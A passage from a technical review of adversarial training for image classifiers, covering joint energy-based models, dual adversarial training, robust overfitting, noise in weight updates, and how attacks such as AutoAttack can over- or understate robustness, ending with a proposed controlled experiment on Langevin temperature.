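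In *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models*, Knopov (2026) repeated the experiment with 40 steps from the beginning. One run reached 92.88% clean accuracy, almost the same as the original, but all four runs diverged between epochs 115 and 132 of a planned 150 (an epoch is one pass through the data). After the first epoch, the largest weight gradient in any stable epoch was 31.8. In the two runs with logs of the collapse, the gradient jumped to about 75,000 and 84,000. The average energy of the samples rose from about −0.3 to more than 37, while the training images' average rose to at most 1.0. This fits the buffer explanation, though Knopov didn't keep the records needed to identify the sample responsible.

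Two of the four runs used a sampler that added a noise-free gradient step before each Langevin step. This sampler didn't prevent the collapse, and in a separate test it generated slightly worse images. Both samplers added noise, so the comparison doesn't show whether noise contributes to the instability.

Other researchers kept the Langevin sampler and tried to make it more stable. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (Sustek, 2023) attributed an imbalance between the two halves of the gradient to poor samples, and changed the training procedure to restore the balance. *JEM++* (Yang and Ji, 2021) limited how far each step could move and started chains from a rough statistical model of the training images. *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (Korst and Asadulaev, 2022) found that training was more stable when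 the classification loss used adversarial examples.

### Dual adversarial training

Yin and colleagues removed the Langevin noise. They first described their method, dual adversarial training (DAT), in *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (October 2025). DAT starts from a PGD-trained network and continues training it with two losses. One is the usual cross-entropy on PGD-perturbed inputs, and the other trains the network to tell real images from generated ones.

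1. Take an image from an outside dataset and choose a random class k.
2. Move the image by up to 40 or 50 steps of fixed ℓ2 length 0.1 in the direction that raises f_k, with no noise and no radius.
3. Lower the loss −log s(−E(x)) − log(1 − s(−E(x̂))), where x is a real image, x̂ is the generated one, and s(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Here PGD attacks a detector of real images. It alters an outside image to make the detector more likely to accept it, and the outer step then trains the network to reject the altered image. *Learning Energy-Based Models with Adversarial Training* (Yin, Li and Rohde, 2022) had already developed this detector without a classifier.

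The table compares methods on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is for an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

| Training | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.9 | 40.5 | 38.4 |
| PGD training | 92.4 | 75.7 | 28.4 |
| DAT, up to 40 steps | 91.9 | 75.8 | 9.1 |
| DAT, up to 50 steps | 90.7 | 74.7 | 7.6 |
| DAT from random noise, up to 105 steps | 92.1 | 75.0 | 12.0 |

DAT is about as robust as PGD training. The second loss improves the images but lowers clean accuracy somewhat when the number of steps rises. With a much larger network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, DAT reached an FID of 3.29 at 256 by 256 pixels, while clean accuracy fell from 78.3% to 75.8%.

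None of the fifteen runs in the stability test diverged. These covered three datasets with five random seeds each.

### Did removing the noise make training stable?

DAT differs from JEM in several ways that could each help. It has no buffer, so a bad sample can't return later. Its loss also has almost no gradient on samples that the network already rejects, because the gradient at a generated image is weighted by s(−E), which is below 10⁻¹⁶ at the energy of 37 in Knopov's collapsed runs. JEM gives every sample full weight.

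Two results from Yin and colleagues show that removing the noise isn't enough to make training stable. When they used ordinary instead of adversarial training for the classification loss, the input gradients of the logits grew by orders of magnitude, even though PGD still generated the images. Training also often diverged when PGD lowered E(x) directly instead of raising the logit of a chosen class. They didn't test DAT with the noise added back, so the noise's effect on stability remains unknown.

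In an idealised analysis, Yin and colleagues also show that the best solution to the new loss gives every real image an energy of zero, whether that kind of image is common or rare. The network therefore learns which images are possible but not how frequent they are. JEM is meant to learn the full density, although it is unlikely to do so with so little noise in its sampler.

### Langevin samples and adversarial examples together

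Some methods use both adversarial examples and Langevin samples. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021) trained on both in the same loop in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*. Jiang and colleagues' more recent version, EB-JDAT, also keeps JEM's noisy sampler for generated images. For images near the training data, it reverses the gradient to raise the energy, and the printed formula omits the noise. The outer step then moves the energies of these perturbed inputs back towards those of the clean images.

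Jiang and colleagues report that EB-JDAT reaches 68.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, almost 11 points above the best adversarial training method in their comparison. However, another table in the paper lists its accuracy under PGD as 66.1%. AutoAttack is the stronger test, so accuracy under it should normally be lower. The figures may come from different checkpoints or settings, but the reversal is a reason to test the model again before relying on the gain.

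They argue that attacks move images into regions of low density, but the energy they plot, −f_y(x), measures only how poorly an image fits its correct label. An attack can raise that energy while making the image more probable overall. Yin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mirza and colleagues in which untargeted attacks raised −f_y(x) while lowering E(x). This result is consistent with the term that PGD and Langevin sampling share.

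## Noise in the weight updates and the overfitting of robust accuracy

The methods so far add noise to images. Noise can also be added to the weight updates in the outer step, where its clearest effect is to reduce robust overfitting. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy falls on test images while it still rises on training images. The drop is large enough to determine the outcome of many comparisons between PGD training and other methods.

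### How PGD training overfits

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, using ten-step PGD at a radius of 8/255. They cut the learning rate tenfold after 100 passes and again after 150. Robust accuracy on test images reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on perturbed training images kept falling.

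The table gives their results for four datasets, in percent. The final robust accuracies are averages over the last five passes.

| Dataset | Radius | Robust, best | Robust, final | Clean, best robust checkpoint | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 63.0 | 49.5 |

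On the first three datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the overfitting. The ImageNet runs started from a network that others had already trained, and their final accuracies fluctuated widely.

Robust overfitting appears only on unseen images, under the same attack used in training, whereas catastrophic overfitting can be detected on the training images with a stronger attack. Single-step training can suffer from robust overfitting without catastrophic overfitting.

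The remedy is early stopping. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the weights that scored best. With an 18-layer network, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, only 0.2 percentage points below the 53.3% they would have got by choosing the weights on the test set itself.

None of the usual regularisers did as well as early stopping when training ran to the end. At the best settings for each, weight decay ended at 44.8% robust accuracy, an absolute-value penalty on the weights at 47.0%, and two kinds of data augmentation at 51.2% and 50.9%. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the decline more gradual but lowered the peak. Wider networks reached higher peaks but still declined. Only combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images labelled by another classifier clearly improved on early stopping alone,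 raising robust accuracy to 59.8%.

### Why the stopping point decides comparisons

TRADES reached a published robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10 with weights saved soon after a learning-rate cut. When Rice and colleagues trained it to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. PGD training reached 57.7% at its best checkpoint, with the same architecture and attack as the published TRADES result. TRADES therefore leads by about eight points if only it is stopped early, but that lead disappears when both methods are.

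ATENT's ten-point lead over PGD training shrank to 0.4 points for the same reason. DALE's lead may also disappear with early stopping. Its best 18-layer network scored 51.7% against PGD-20. Early-stopped PGD training reached 53.1%, though against a slightly weaker ten-step attack.

Comparing only final robust accuracy is especially likely to mislead when training is noisy, because anything that slows the fit to the training images can delay the decline in robust accuracy. After 200 passes through the training data, a noisy run can have higher robust accuracy than a PGD run without ever exceeding the PGD run's earlier peak.

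### Gaussian noise in the weight gradients

Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, took the idea of noisy weight updates from differential privacy. A training method is differentially private if replacing one training example barely changes the probability of any outcome. They proved that such a method must also behave similarly on training and test data. For any quantity between 0 and 1, the averages on the two sets differ by at most

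(eˢ − 1)/(eˢ + 1),

where s measures the loss of privacy and a second, usually tiny, privacy parameter is set to zero. The quantity can be whether the model labels an image correctly after a PGD attack, so the bound covers robust accuracy. At s = 0.1 the gap is at most 5 percentage points, and at s = 1 it is at most 46.

Private training normally clips each example's gradient to a fixed length and then adds noise. Because this often lowers accuracy, Kulynych and colleagues kept the noise and dropped the clipping. Their outer step is

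θ ← θ − α(g + σξ),

where α is the learning rate, g is the gradient of the loss on a batch of PGD-perturbed images, and ξ is again standard Gaussian noise. Without clipping, one example can move the weights arbitrarily far, so the guarantee no longer applies and the case for the method rests on experiments.

For an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without noise, robust accuracy was about 30 points higher on training images than on test images. Every noise level tested, up to σ = 0.01, reduced this gap to less than 10 points. At σ = 0.0005, robust accuracy on test images was higher than with PGD training run to the end and comparable to early-stopped PGD. Larger values of σ lowered robust test accuracy.

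The gap between training and test accuracy shrank by more than 20 points, and most of that must have come from lower training accuracy. The best noise level roughly matched early stopping, which raised test accuracy by about 8 points in the wide network of Rice and colleagues. A smaller gap is therefore poor evidence of a better classifier unless test accuracy also rises.

This outer step has the form of the Langevin update that Welling and Teh used to sample weights. Its noise has variance α²σ² per weight, which corresponds to a temperature of ασ²/2. With a typical learning rate of 0.1 and no momentum, σ = 0.0005 gives a temperature of about 0.00000001. Sampling from the posterior distribution for 50,000 images requires a temperature of 1/50,000, about 1,600 times higher. Random batch selection also adds noise, but the injected noise is far too small to make this a posterior sampler. The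 injected noise is better described as a regulariser whose strength the experimenters tuned.

### PGD training as a stochastic differential equation

Even without injected noise, the outer step is random because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. Sun, Sinha and Zhang (2023), in *Enhance Diffusion to Improve Robust Generalization*, modelled PGD training in continuous time to find out how this randomness affects the robust gap. Their equation is

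dθ = −( A + (K + ½)αA² )θ dt + √(α/b) · AB dW.

Here θ is the distance of the weights from a minimum of the loss, A is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights, K is the number of inner steps and b is the batch size. The matrix B describes the batch noise, and dW is the continuous-time version of a fresh Gaussian draw. The first term pulls the weights towards the minimum, and the second, called the diffusion, spreads them around it.

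In the long run the weights follow a Gaussian distribution, which is wider when α/b is larger or the batches are noisier. Sun and colleagues then use a standard bound, by which the gap between training and test loss is, with probability at least 1 − p, no more than

√[ (KL + log(1/p) + log N + 2) / (2N − 1) ].

N is the number of training images, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the long-run distribution from a broad Gaussian fixed before training. Widening a narrow distribution brings it closer to the broad one, which tightens the bound. A higher learning rate or a smaller batch should therefore reduce the robust gap.

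In the theory, widening the distribution helps only until it is as broad as the fixed Gaussian. The bound also applies to the gap rather than to test accuracy, and the analysis assumes a quadratic loss, constant Gaussian noise, and the same fixed learning rate for the inner and outer steps.

The role of K in the equation is also odd. K uphill steps in the weights of a quadratic loss would move θ to about θ + KαAθ, where the gradient is Aθ + KαA²θ, and K enters the equation in exactly this way. PGD moves the input instead, which should introduce derivatives with respect to the pixels, but the equation has none. The equation seems closer to a model of training with perturbed weights than with perturbed images.

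### Results for learning rate and batch noise

Sun and colleagues mainly varied the learning rate, because small batches make adversarial training very slow. They also tested their own method, Diffusion Enhanced Adversarial Training (DEAT), which is meant to amplify the batch noise. The table shows the percentage robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD at 8/255, averaged over three runs. SENet and VGG are two other image classifiers.

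| Learning rate | ResNet-18: PGD | ResNet-18: DEAT | SENet: PGD | SENet: DEAT | VGG: PGD | VGG: DEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 44.1 | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.2 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| 0.10 | 47.2 | 48.8 | 48.4 | 50.3 | 45.8 | 47.7 |
| 0.30 | 50.0 | 52.5 | 50.8 | 52.9 | 48.8 | 49.3 |

Robust accuracy rises with the learning rate for all three networks, as predicted. But Rice and colleagues had found the opposite at high learning rates. For their 18-layer network, raising the initial learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered the best robust accuracy from 53.3% to 51.3%, and raising it to 0.5 lowered it to 49.0%. A higher rate after the first cut also reduced robust accuracy.

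The two sets of results may differ because the researchers measured accuracy at different points in training. Rice and colleagues reported accuracy at the best checkpoint. If the accuracies in the table come from later in training, a higher learning rate may help by slowing overfitting without raising peak accuracy. All the ResNet-18 results in the table, including DEAT's 52.5%, are below the 53.1% that early stopping gave the same type of network.

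DEAT keeps two running averages of the gradient, one over odd-numbered steps and one over even-numbered steps. Each update follows twice the newer average minus the older one. This multiplies the noise variance by five if the two averages have independent noise. DEAT divides the learning rate by √5 to compensate.

The differential equation assumes that the noise at each step is independent, but in DEAT it isn't. Each average gradient enters one update with weight 2 and the next with weight −1, so the second update cancels half of what the first added. Over many steps, each batch's gradient moves the weights by α/√5 times that gradient in total. The long-run spread of the weights should therefore be narrower than for plain gradient steps at learning rate α, but the theory requires a wider one. DEAT's improvement is consistent across networks and learning rates, but this theory doesn't explain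 it.

Sun and colleagues chose this design because earlier work suggested that random noise improves generalisation only if its covariance suits the shape of the loss. The results of Kulynych and colleagues seem to contradict this, since their noise was the same in every direction. Both could be right if such noise limits overfitting but doesn't improve on the best checkpoint of PGD training.

### Stability, kinks and inaccurate attacks

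Noise in the weight updates directly affects how the weights fit the training set. Langevin noise is added to the images, so it can affect the weights only through the gradients at those images. Three theoretical analyses are relevant to whether this should help generalisation, but none covers a Langevin inner loop, so applying them here requires inference.

Xing, Song and Cheng, in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* (2021), studied how far the final weights can move when one training example changes. The less they move, the smaller the gap between training and test loss can be. For a loss that is convex in the weights, the movement after k outer steps on N images can be of order

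α√k + αk/N.

For ordinary training on a smooth convex loss, only the second term appears. The first term doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. With 78,000 steps and 50,000 images, roughly the scale of a 200-pass run on CIFAR-10, the first term is about 180 times the second, ignoring constants.

The extra term arises because taking a maximum over perturbations can put kinks in a smooth loss. In linear regression with perturbations of length up to ε, the worst-case loss is (|r| + ε‖θ‖)², where r is the prediction error on the clean input and θ is the weight vector. This loss has kinks where r or θ is zero. If ε instead limits each coordinate separately, so that the allowed perturbations form a cube, the loss has kinks wherever any single weight is zero.

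Xing and colleagues proposed adding Gaussian noise to both the weights and the images before each attack, so that training rarely lands near a kink. The outer step computes the gradient with the noisy weights but updates the original ones. For linear regression and two simple classifiers, they proved that this method makes the first term shrink as the dataset grows.

That favours adding noise before the attack, but their result on inaccurate attacks is evidence against adding it during the attack. If the inner loop ends a distance Δ from the worst perturbation, the bound gains a term proportional to Δαk, which the injected noise doesn't remove. In the linear CIFAR-10 example at T = 1/3,072, a Gibbs sample typically lies 0.49 from the best corner, or 28% of the length of the FGSM perturbation. ATENT's much smaller noise would cause almost no such error.

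A simulation slightly supports the concern. Xing and colleagues computed exact attacks on a linear regression, then added noise to the finished perturbations. With an attack radius of 0.4, the test loss under attack rose from 4.929 to 4.940, more than chance would explain over 100 repetitions. The gap between test and training loss grew from 0.063 to 0.068, but its standard error was about 0.02.

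The concern also assumes that the sampler is meant to find the maximum. If the objective is the soft maximum instead, an exact Gibbs sample has no attack error, and the soft maximum of a smooth loss is smooth at any positive temperature. Its second derivatives are the average second derivatives of the loss plus the covariance of the loss's weight gradients divided by T. At low temperature the covariance term can be very large, so the soft maximum bends almost as sharply as a kink. This reasoning goes beyond the paper, but it implies that Langevin sampling should make training more stable mainly at temperatures high enough that its perturbations are weak.

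The CIFAR-10 experiment tests noise in the weights and adds none to the images beyond ordinary augmentation by random crops and flips. The table shows robust accuracy (%) at 8/255, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Training images | Test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation or weight noise | 75.53 | 37.06 | 38.47 |
| Augmentation | 50.49 | 36.16 | 14.32 |
| Augmentation and weight noise | 47.94 | 37.64 | 10.30 |

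Augmentation narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy by lowering training accuracy, and did not improve test accuracy. Weight noise raised test accuracy by 1.5 points. With TRADES and perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 0.5, it raised test accuracy by 4.5 points, from 57.0% to 61.5%. Here too, early stopping might have produced some of these gains. We can't infer from this experiment what pixel noise would do, either inside the inner loop or before it.

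### How far nearby perturbations scatter

In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, Tian (2025) asked whether the perturbed images themselves become harder to learn from. Tian saved networks at several points during PGD training on CIFAR-10 and used each one to perturb both the training and test images. Tian then trained a new network on the fixed perturbed training images, without further attacks.

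Every new network fitted its training images perfectly. The test error was 4.13% on clean images, 6.06% with perturbations from an untrained network, 11.38% with perturbations from a network after 80 passes of PGD training, and 24.89% with perturbations from a network after 200 passes. All the perturbations had the same radius.

Tian explains the rise by local dispersion, which measures how far apart the attack sends two slightly different copies of an image. If u and v are two small random changes to image x, and Q(x) is the perturbed version of x, the local dispersion is the average of

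‖Q(x + u) − Q(x + v)‖².

When this is large, a perturbed training image gives little information about the perturbed version of a similar test image. Tian proves that the average gap between training and test loss is at most

(2/√N) · ( β√D + βε√n + B ),

where D is the average local dispersion, β limits how fast the loss can change with the input, n is the number of pixel values and B is the largest possible loss. Measured dispersion increased during PGD training along with the gap.

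The bound is less sensitive to dispersion than the experiment might suggest. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ε√n is 1.74, and √D can't exceed about 2.46 if the small changes to the image are negligible. Raising dispersion from zero to its maximum therefore multiplies the bound by at most 2.4.

The experiment is also confounded because the saved networks had trained on the same images that they later perturbed for the new networks. A network that has partly memorised its training images may perturb them differently from test images, which would create a mismatch between the new network's training and test data. The theorem assumes that the perturbed training images are a fresh sample, which holds only for the untrained network. Using images that the saved network had not trained on would remove this problem.

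The bound has mixed implications for Langevin perturbations. Noise makes the perturbations vary even for identical images. In the linear example at T = 1/3,072, two Gibbs samples for one image are typically 0.49 apart, whereas FGSM gives the same perturbation every time. Noise therefore adds dispersion at pixels whose gradient has a stable sign.

Noise can reduce the variance of the perturbation at pixels where small changes to the image flip the gradient's sign. FGSM moves such a pixel from one end of its range to the other, so the variance is ε² if both signs are equally likely. A Gibbs sample stops short of the ends, and its variance is 0.68ε² at the temperature that keeps 80% of the gain and ε²/3 at high temperature. Whether Langevin sampling helps on balance depends on how many pixels have unstable signs, and nobody has measured that number for a Langevin inner loop.

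In a separate stability analysis, Tian also attributes robust overfitting partly to PGD's sign function, which can turn a tiny difference in gradients into a large difference in perturbations. This seems to be a reason to prefer the raw gradient of the standard Langevin update to the signed steps that ATENT and DALE probably used. But Tian finds similar problems in a broader class of iterative attacks, so dropping the sign may not be enough.

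### Adversarial training as adaptive regularisation

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, derives the training dynamics of models that depend on the input through a single weighted sum, such as linear and logistic regression. The radius limits the perturbation's ℓ2 length, and each inner step finds the exact maximum. For least squares, the loss is again (|r| + ε‖θ‖)², which expands to

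r² + 2ε‖θ‖|r| + ε²‖θ‖².

The last two terms penalise large weights, and the middle one does so more strongly when the prediction error is large. Sabelli shows that, with many input dimensions, the loss evolves, up to constant factors, as in ordinary least squares with a learning rate and a squared weight penalty that both adapt during training. No constant learning rate guarantees that every step brings the weights closer to the best robust solution, even when the labels have no noise.

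Sabelli doesn't consider input noise. In this model, adding independent Gaussian noise of variance s² to each input value after the attack increases the average loss by s²‖θ‖², which is ordinary weight decay. If the noise vector is typically as long as the attack radius, s² is ε²/n, so this penalty is only 1/n of the attack's ε²‖θ‖².

In the calculation, input noise regularises the model, but only very slightly, and weight decay could provide the same effect directly. The calculation can't show whether the noise would prevent robust overfitting, because Sabelli uses a new example at every step, so the model never has a fixed training set to memorise.

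## How to test whether the noise helped

Neither theory nor the published comparisons show how much Langevin noise contributes to robustness. A fair test has to vary only the noise and evaluate the resulting networks with an attack strong enough to rank them correctly.

### How attacks overstate robustness

An attack that stops too early misses perturbations that a longer one would find, but adding steps helps only up to a point. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at several fixed step sizes. The loss tended to level off below the values reached with an adaptive step size.

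An attack can also fail because the gradient misleads it. With logits z and probabilities p, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input is

∇L = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ p_k ∇z_k,

where the sum runs over the wrong classes k. If the network is extremely confident in the correct class y, every coefficient is close to zero and the computer may round the whole gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 can cause this without changing a single prediction.

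In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 81.3% on clean images, 79.7% against a 100-step attack on cross-entropy, and 40.2% against their full set of attacks. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD far more effective.

Gradients can be misleading even when they don't vanish, as in the Fashion-MNIST networks of Schwinn and colleagues. A warning sign is that a gradient-free attack lowers accuracy more than gradient-based attacks do. For another network in Croce and Hein's tables, robust accuracy was 20.4% under random search and 32.3% under the best gradient attack.

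### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, combines four attacks with fixed settings. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network withstands all four. The last column gives the robust accuracy (%) of a published TRADES network on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031, or about 8/255.

| Attack | Method | Budget per image | TRADES network |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD on cross-entropy with an automatic step size | 100 steps | 55.28 |
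| APGD-T | The same search on a different loss, aimed at one wrong class at a time | 100 steps for each of 9 classes | 53.10 |
| FAB-T | Search for the smallest perturbation that reaches a chosen wrong class | 100 steps for each of 9 classes | 53.45 |
| Square Attack | Random search that uses only the network's outputs | 5,000 tries | 59.43 |
| All four | | | 53.08 |

APGD sets its step size automatically, starting at twice the radius. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped rising. It then resumes the search from the perturbed input with the highest loss so far.

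The different loss in APGD-T is a version of the difference of logits ratio,

(largest wrong logit − z_y) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

Adding a constant to every logit or multiplying them all by a positive number leaves this ratio unchanged, so very large logits can't obscure the gradient in the way described above. The targeted version puts the chosen class's logit in the numerator and slightly changes the denominator.

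The TRADES network's published robust accuracy was 56.43%, and AutoAttack lowered it by 3.35 points. Most of AutoAttack's advantage over ordinary PGD comes from the change of loss. Across 43 networks, the best fixed-step PGD on cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.8%. Adapting the step size lowered this to 54.0%, and also replacing cross-entropy with the logit-ratio loss lowered it to 48.5%.

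AutoAttack accuracy cannot be estimated by subtracting a constant from PGD-20 accuracy, because the drop varies too much between networks. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 of the 49 deterministic networks that Croce and Hein tested. One CIFAR-10 network fell from a reported 68.7% to 36.5%, below the 44.0% of the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a network trained with a noise-free single-step method scored 51.3% against 50-step PGD and 42.4% against AutoAttack.

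AutoAttack accuracy is still an upper limit on robust accuracy. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) automatically assembled other combinations of attacks in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*. For 29 of 45 leading defences, they found lower robust accuracy than any earlier evaluation had.

### The best results on RobustBench

RobustBench ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The highest CIFAR-10 score at a perturbation size of 8/255 is 73.71%, about 20 points above the 53.4% that Rice and colleagues reached by training with PGD and early stopping.

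The leading network's extra synthetic training images probably explain much of this gap. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked two networks that other researchers had trained in 2023 with extra images generated by a diffusion model. Under APGD-T alone, the 70-layer network scored 70.7% and the 28-layer network 67.3%. The 28-layer network is as wide as the one used for ATENT and has fewer layers, yet it is about 14 points more robust than the early-stopped PGD network. The reported leads of ATENT and DALE over well-tuned PGD training are a few points at most.

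### AutoAttack and Langevin training

Nobody appears to have published AutoAttack results for ATENT, DALE or PAT, and the attacks used in those papers can give very inaccurate estimates of robustness. For example, Jagatap and colleagues list a TRADES network with 84.92% clean accuracy, which matches the network in the table above and is almost certainly the same one. Its robust accuracy was 62.67% under their Carlini–Wagner attack, nearly ten points higher than under AutoAttack. ATENT scored nearly the same under the Carlini–Wagner attack, so that score is weak evidence of robustness.

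DALE's lead may depend on the attack's loss. Andi Zhang and colleagues tested 18-layer CIFAR-10 networks with PGD-20 and a 20-step Carlini–Wagner attack. TRADES led PGD training by 3.0 points under PGD-20 but by only 1.0 under Carlini–Wagner, and MART's lead shrank from 5.5 points to 2.1. Robey and colleagues trained DALE with the same divergence as TRADES, so DALE's lead over PGD training could shrink too.

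AutoAttack results are available for JEM, which uses Langevin steps to generate images. Under AutoAttack, JEM's robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from a reported 19.8% to 6.4% without cleaning at test time, and from 47.6% to 9.9% with ten Langevin cleaning steps. The benefit of cleaning shrank from 28 points to less than 4, even though Croce and Hein reused the perturbed inputs they had found for the network without cleaning, rather than attacking the cleaning procedure directly. EB-JDAT also has an AutoAttack score, but it is doubtful.

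### When 97% became 2%

A weak test can be badly misleading, as it was for Bayesian neural networks. These networks have a probability distribution over their weights and average the predictions of several networks sampled from it. Carbone and colleagues (2020) and Bortolussi and colleagues (2022) reported that this made MNIST classifiers highly robust without adversarial training. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the published code, corrected the attacks and obtained the following robust accuracies (%).

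| How the weights were sampled | FGSM, reported | FGSM, corrected | PGD-40, reported | PGD-40, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 96.0 | 11.6 | 97.0 | 2.2 |
| Variational inference | 93.6 | 51.5 | 93.8 | 0.07 |

Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the weights and samples from it. In the reported figures, 40 steps did slightly less damage than one, which was already a warning sign.

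Feng and colleagues found three errors. One error was that the code applied softmax twice. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23 and a probability of 0 into 0.085, so the loss can only range from about 1.5 to 2.5. Another was that very large logits caused numerical overflow, which set the gradients to zero for a large fraction of the images.

The third error was to average the gradients of the networks' separate losses instead of using the gradient of the loss for their averaged prediction. Suppose ten networks each give the correct label a probability near 1, and an attack drives one of them down to 10⁻²⁰. The average loss rises by about 4.6, but the averaged prediction still gives the correct label a probability of about 0.9. An attack on the average loss can therefore appear to make progress without changing the predicted label.

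Feng and colleagues also trained their own Bayesian networks with several methods. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGD-40 reduced the 18-layer Bayesian networks to between 4.2% and 5.3% accuracy, and an ordinary network to 4.7%. The Bayesian networks had random weights and no adversarial training, so the result isn't evidence against Langevin perturbations. But it shows that errors in an attack can produce an apparent gain of more than 90 points.

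They recommend monitoring the gradients during an attack and increasing the radius until the network fails. If accuracy stays high at a very large radius, the attack is probably flawed.

### Randomness in training and at test time

ATENT, DALE and PAT use noise only to make training inputs. The trained network always gives the same output for the same image, provided that layers such as dropout and batch normalisation are in test mode. Backpropagation therefore gives the attacker the exact gradient, and averaging over 20 repeats would produce the same gradient with 20 times the computation. The network can still have misleading gradients, so it needs to be tested with AutoAttack, like any other network.

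A network that is random at test time gives a different gradient on each run. A single gradient may mostly reflect one draw of the noise, and a perturbation that fools the network on that draw may fail on the next. Croce and Hein therefore averaged 20 gradients at every step and measured accuracy over five runs. For one defence with a random component, they measured a robust accuracy of 26.3%, compared with the reported 52.8%.

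If the network predicts by averaging the outputs of several draws, the attack should target the loss of that average. Feng and colleagues re-examined a Bayesian defence that its designers had attacked using only one randomly chosen network. After they corrected this and the attack's settings, accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 0.16 fell from 11.4% to 4.2%.

### An experiment that changes only the temperature

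In the published comparisons with PGD training, ATENT changes the projection and loss averaging as well as adding noise. DALE also changes the loss functions, and PAT also changes the starting point, number of steps and perturbation size.

A better experiment would run the same code at T = 0, which is PGD training, and at several positive temperatures. Every run would start from a uniformly random point in the cube and take ten steps of 2/255 along the sign of the gradient, adding the noise and then projecting after each step. Each run would use ten gradient computations per image. The table gives a reasonable range of temperatures for a radius of 8/255.

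| Noise per step, as a share of the radius | Noise in brightness steps | T | Total over ten steps without clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.000006 | 3% of the radius |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.0006 | 32% |
| 30% | 2.4 | 0.006 | 95% |
| 100% | 8 | 0.06 | 316% |

ATENT's noise on CIFAR-10 was about 0.4% of the radius per step, below the lowest positive setting here. A comparison at that level would probably show no difference, and that result would be weak evidence about the effect of stronger noise. Testing the sampling idea itself would require a second series with raw gradients and a suitable step size.

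Jagatap and colleagues trained one version of ATENT with strong noise, for use with randomised smoothing. This version and their ordinary ℓ2 version both used a 20-layer network. The ordinary version, with a noise scale of 0.001, had 85.4% clean accuracy and 65.1% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The noisier version, with noise of 0.12 per pixel in every step, had 72.1% clean accuracy and 64.5% robust accuracy at a smaller radius of 0.435. The noisier version also had a smaller intended training radius, which would normally raise clean accuracy, so the noise probably caused the 13-point drop.

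Noise can also weaken the perturbations, which may change accuracy in the same way as training at a smaller radius. The experiment therefore needs PGD runs at 6/255 and 7/255. If a noisy run is no better than these on both clean and robust accuracy, a smaller radius would have worked as well. Another control should add the noise once, before the first step, with the same total variance as one of the Langevin runs. This would show whether spreading the noise over the steps matters.

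Perturbation strength is easier to compare on a single fixed network. Jagatap and colleagues attacked their own trained network with ATENT's inner loop and judged the attack similar in strength to PGD. At a radius of 8/255, robust accuracy was 59.7% under ATENT's attack and 57.2% under PGD-20. At 12/255, it was 47.5% under ATENT's attack and 39.4% under PGD-20, so ATENT's attack was clearly weaker at that radius.

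All runs should follow the same stopping rule, such as keeping the weights with the highest robust accuracy on 1,000 held-out training images. The comparison should also include accuracy at the end of training, because noise might delay robust overfitting without raising the peak. After the learning rate fell at pass 76, ATENT's robust accuracy on test images rose sharply and then immediately declined.

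Researchers also have to choose the temperature on held-out images, then do new runs with different random seeds. Even if four temperatures are equally good, the best of four single runs will score about one standard deviation above their true average.

The final networks should be tested with both AutoAttack at 8/255 and random noise at several scales, since PAT's results moved in opposite directions on the two kinds of test. The noise test should count every image, including those the network misclassifies without noise. With 100 random draws for each of 10,000 images, the draws add an error of at most 0.05 percentage points.

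### How small a difference the test can detect

If a network labels a share p of n test images correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

√( p(1 − p)/n ).

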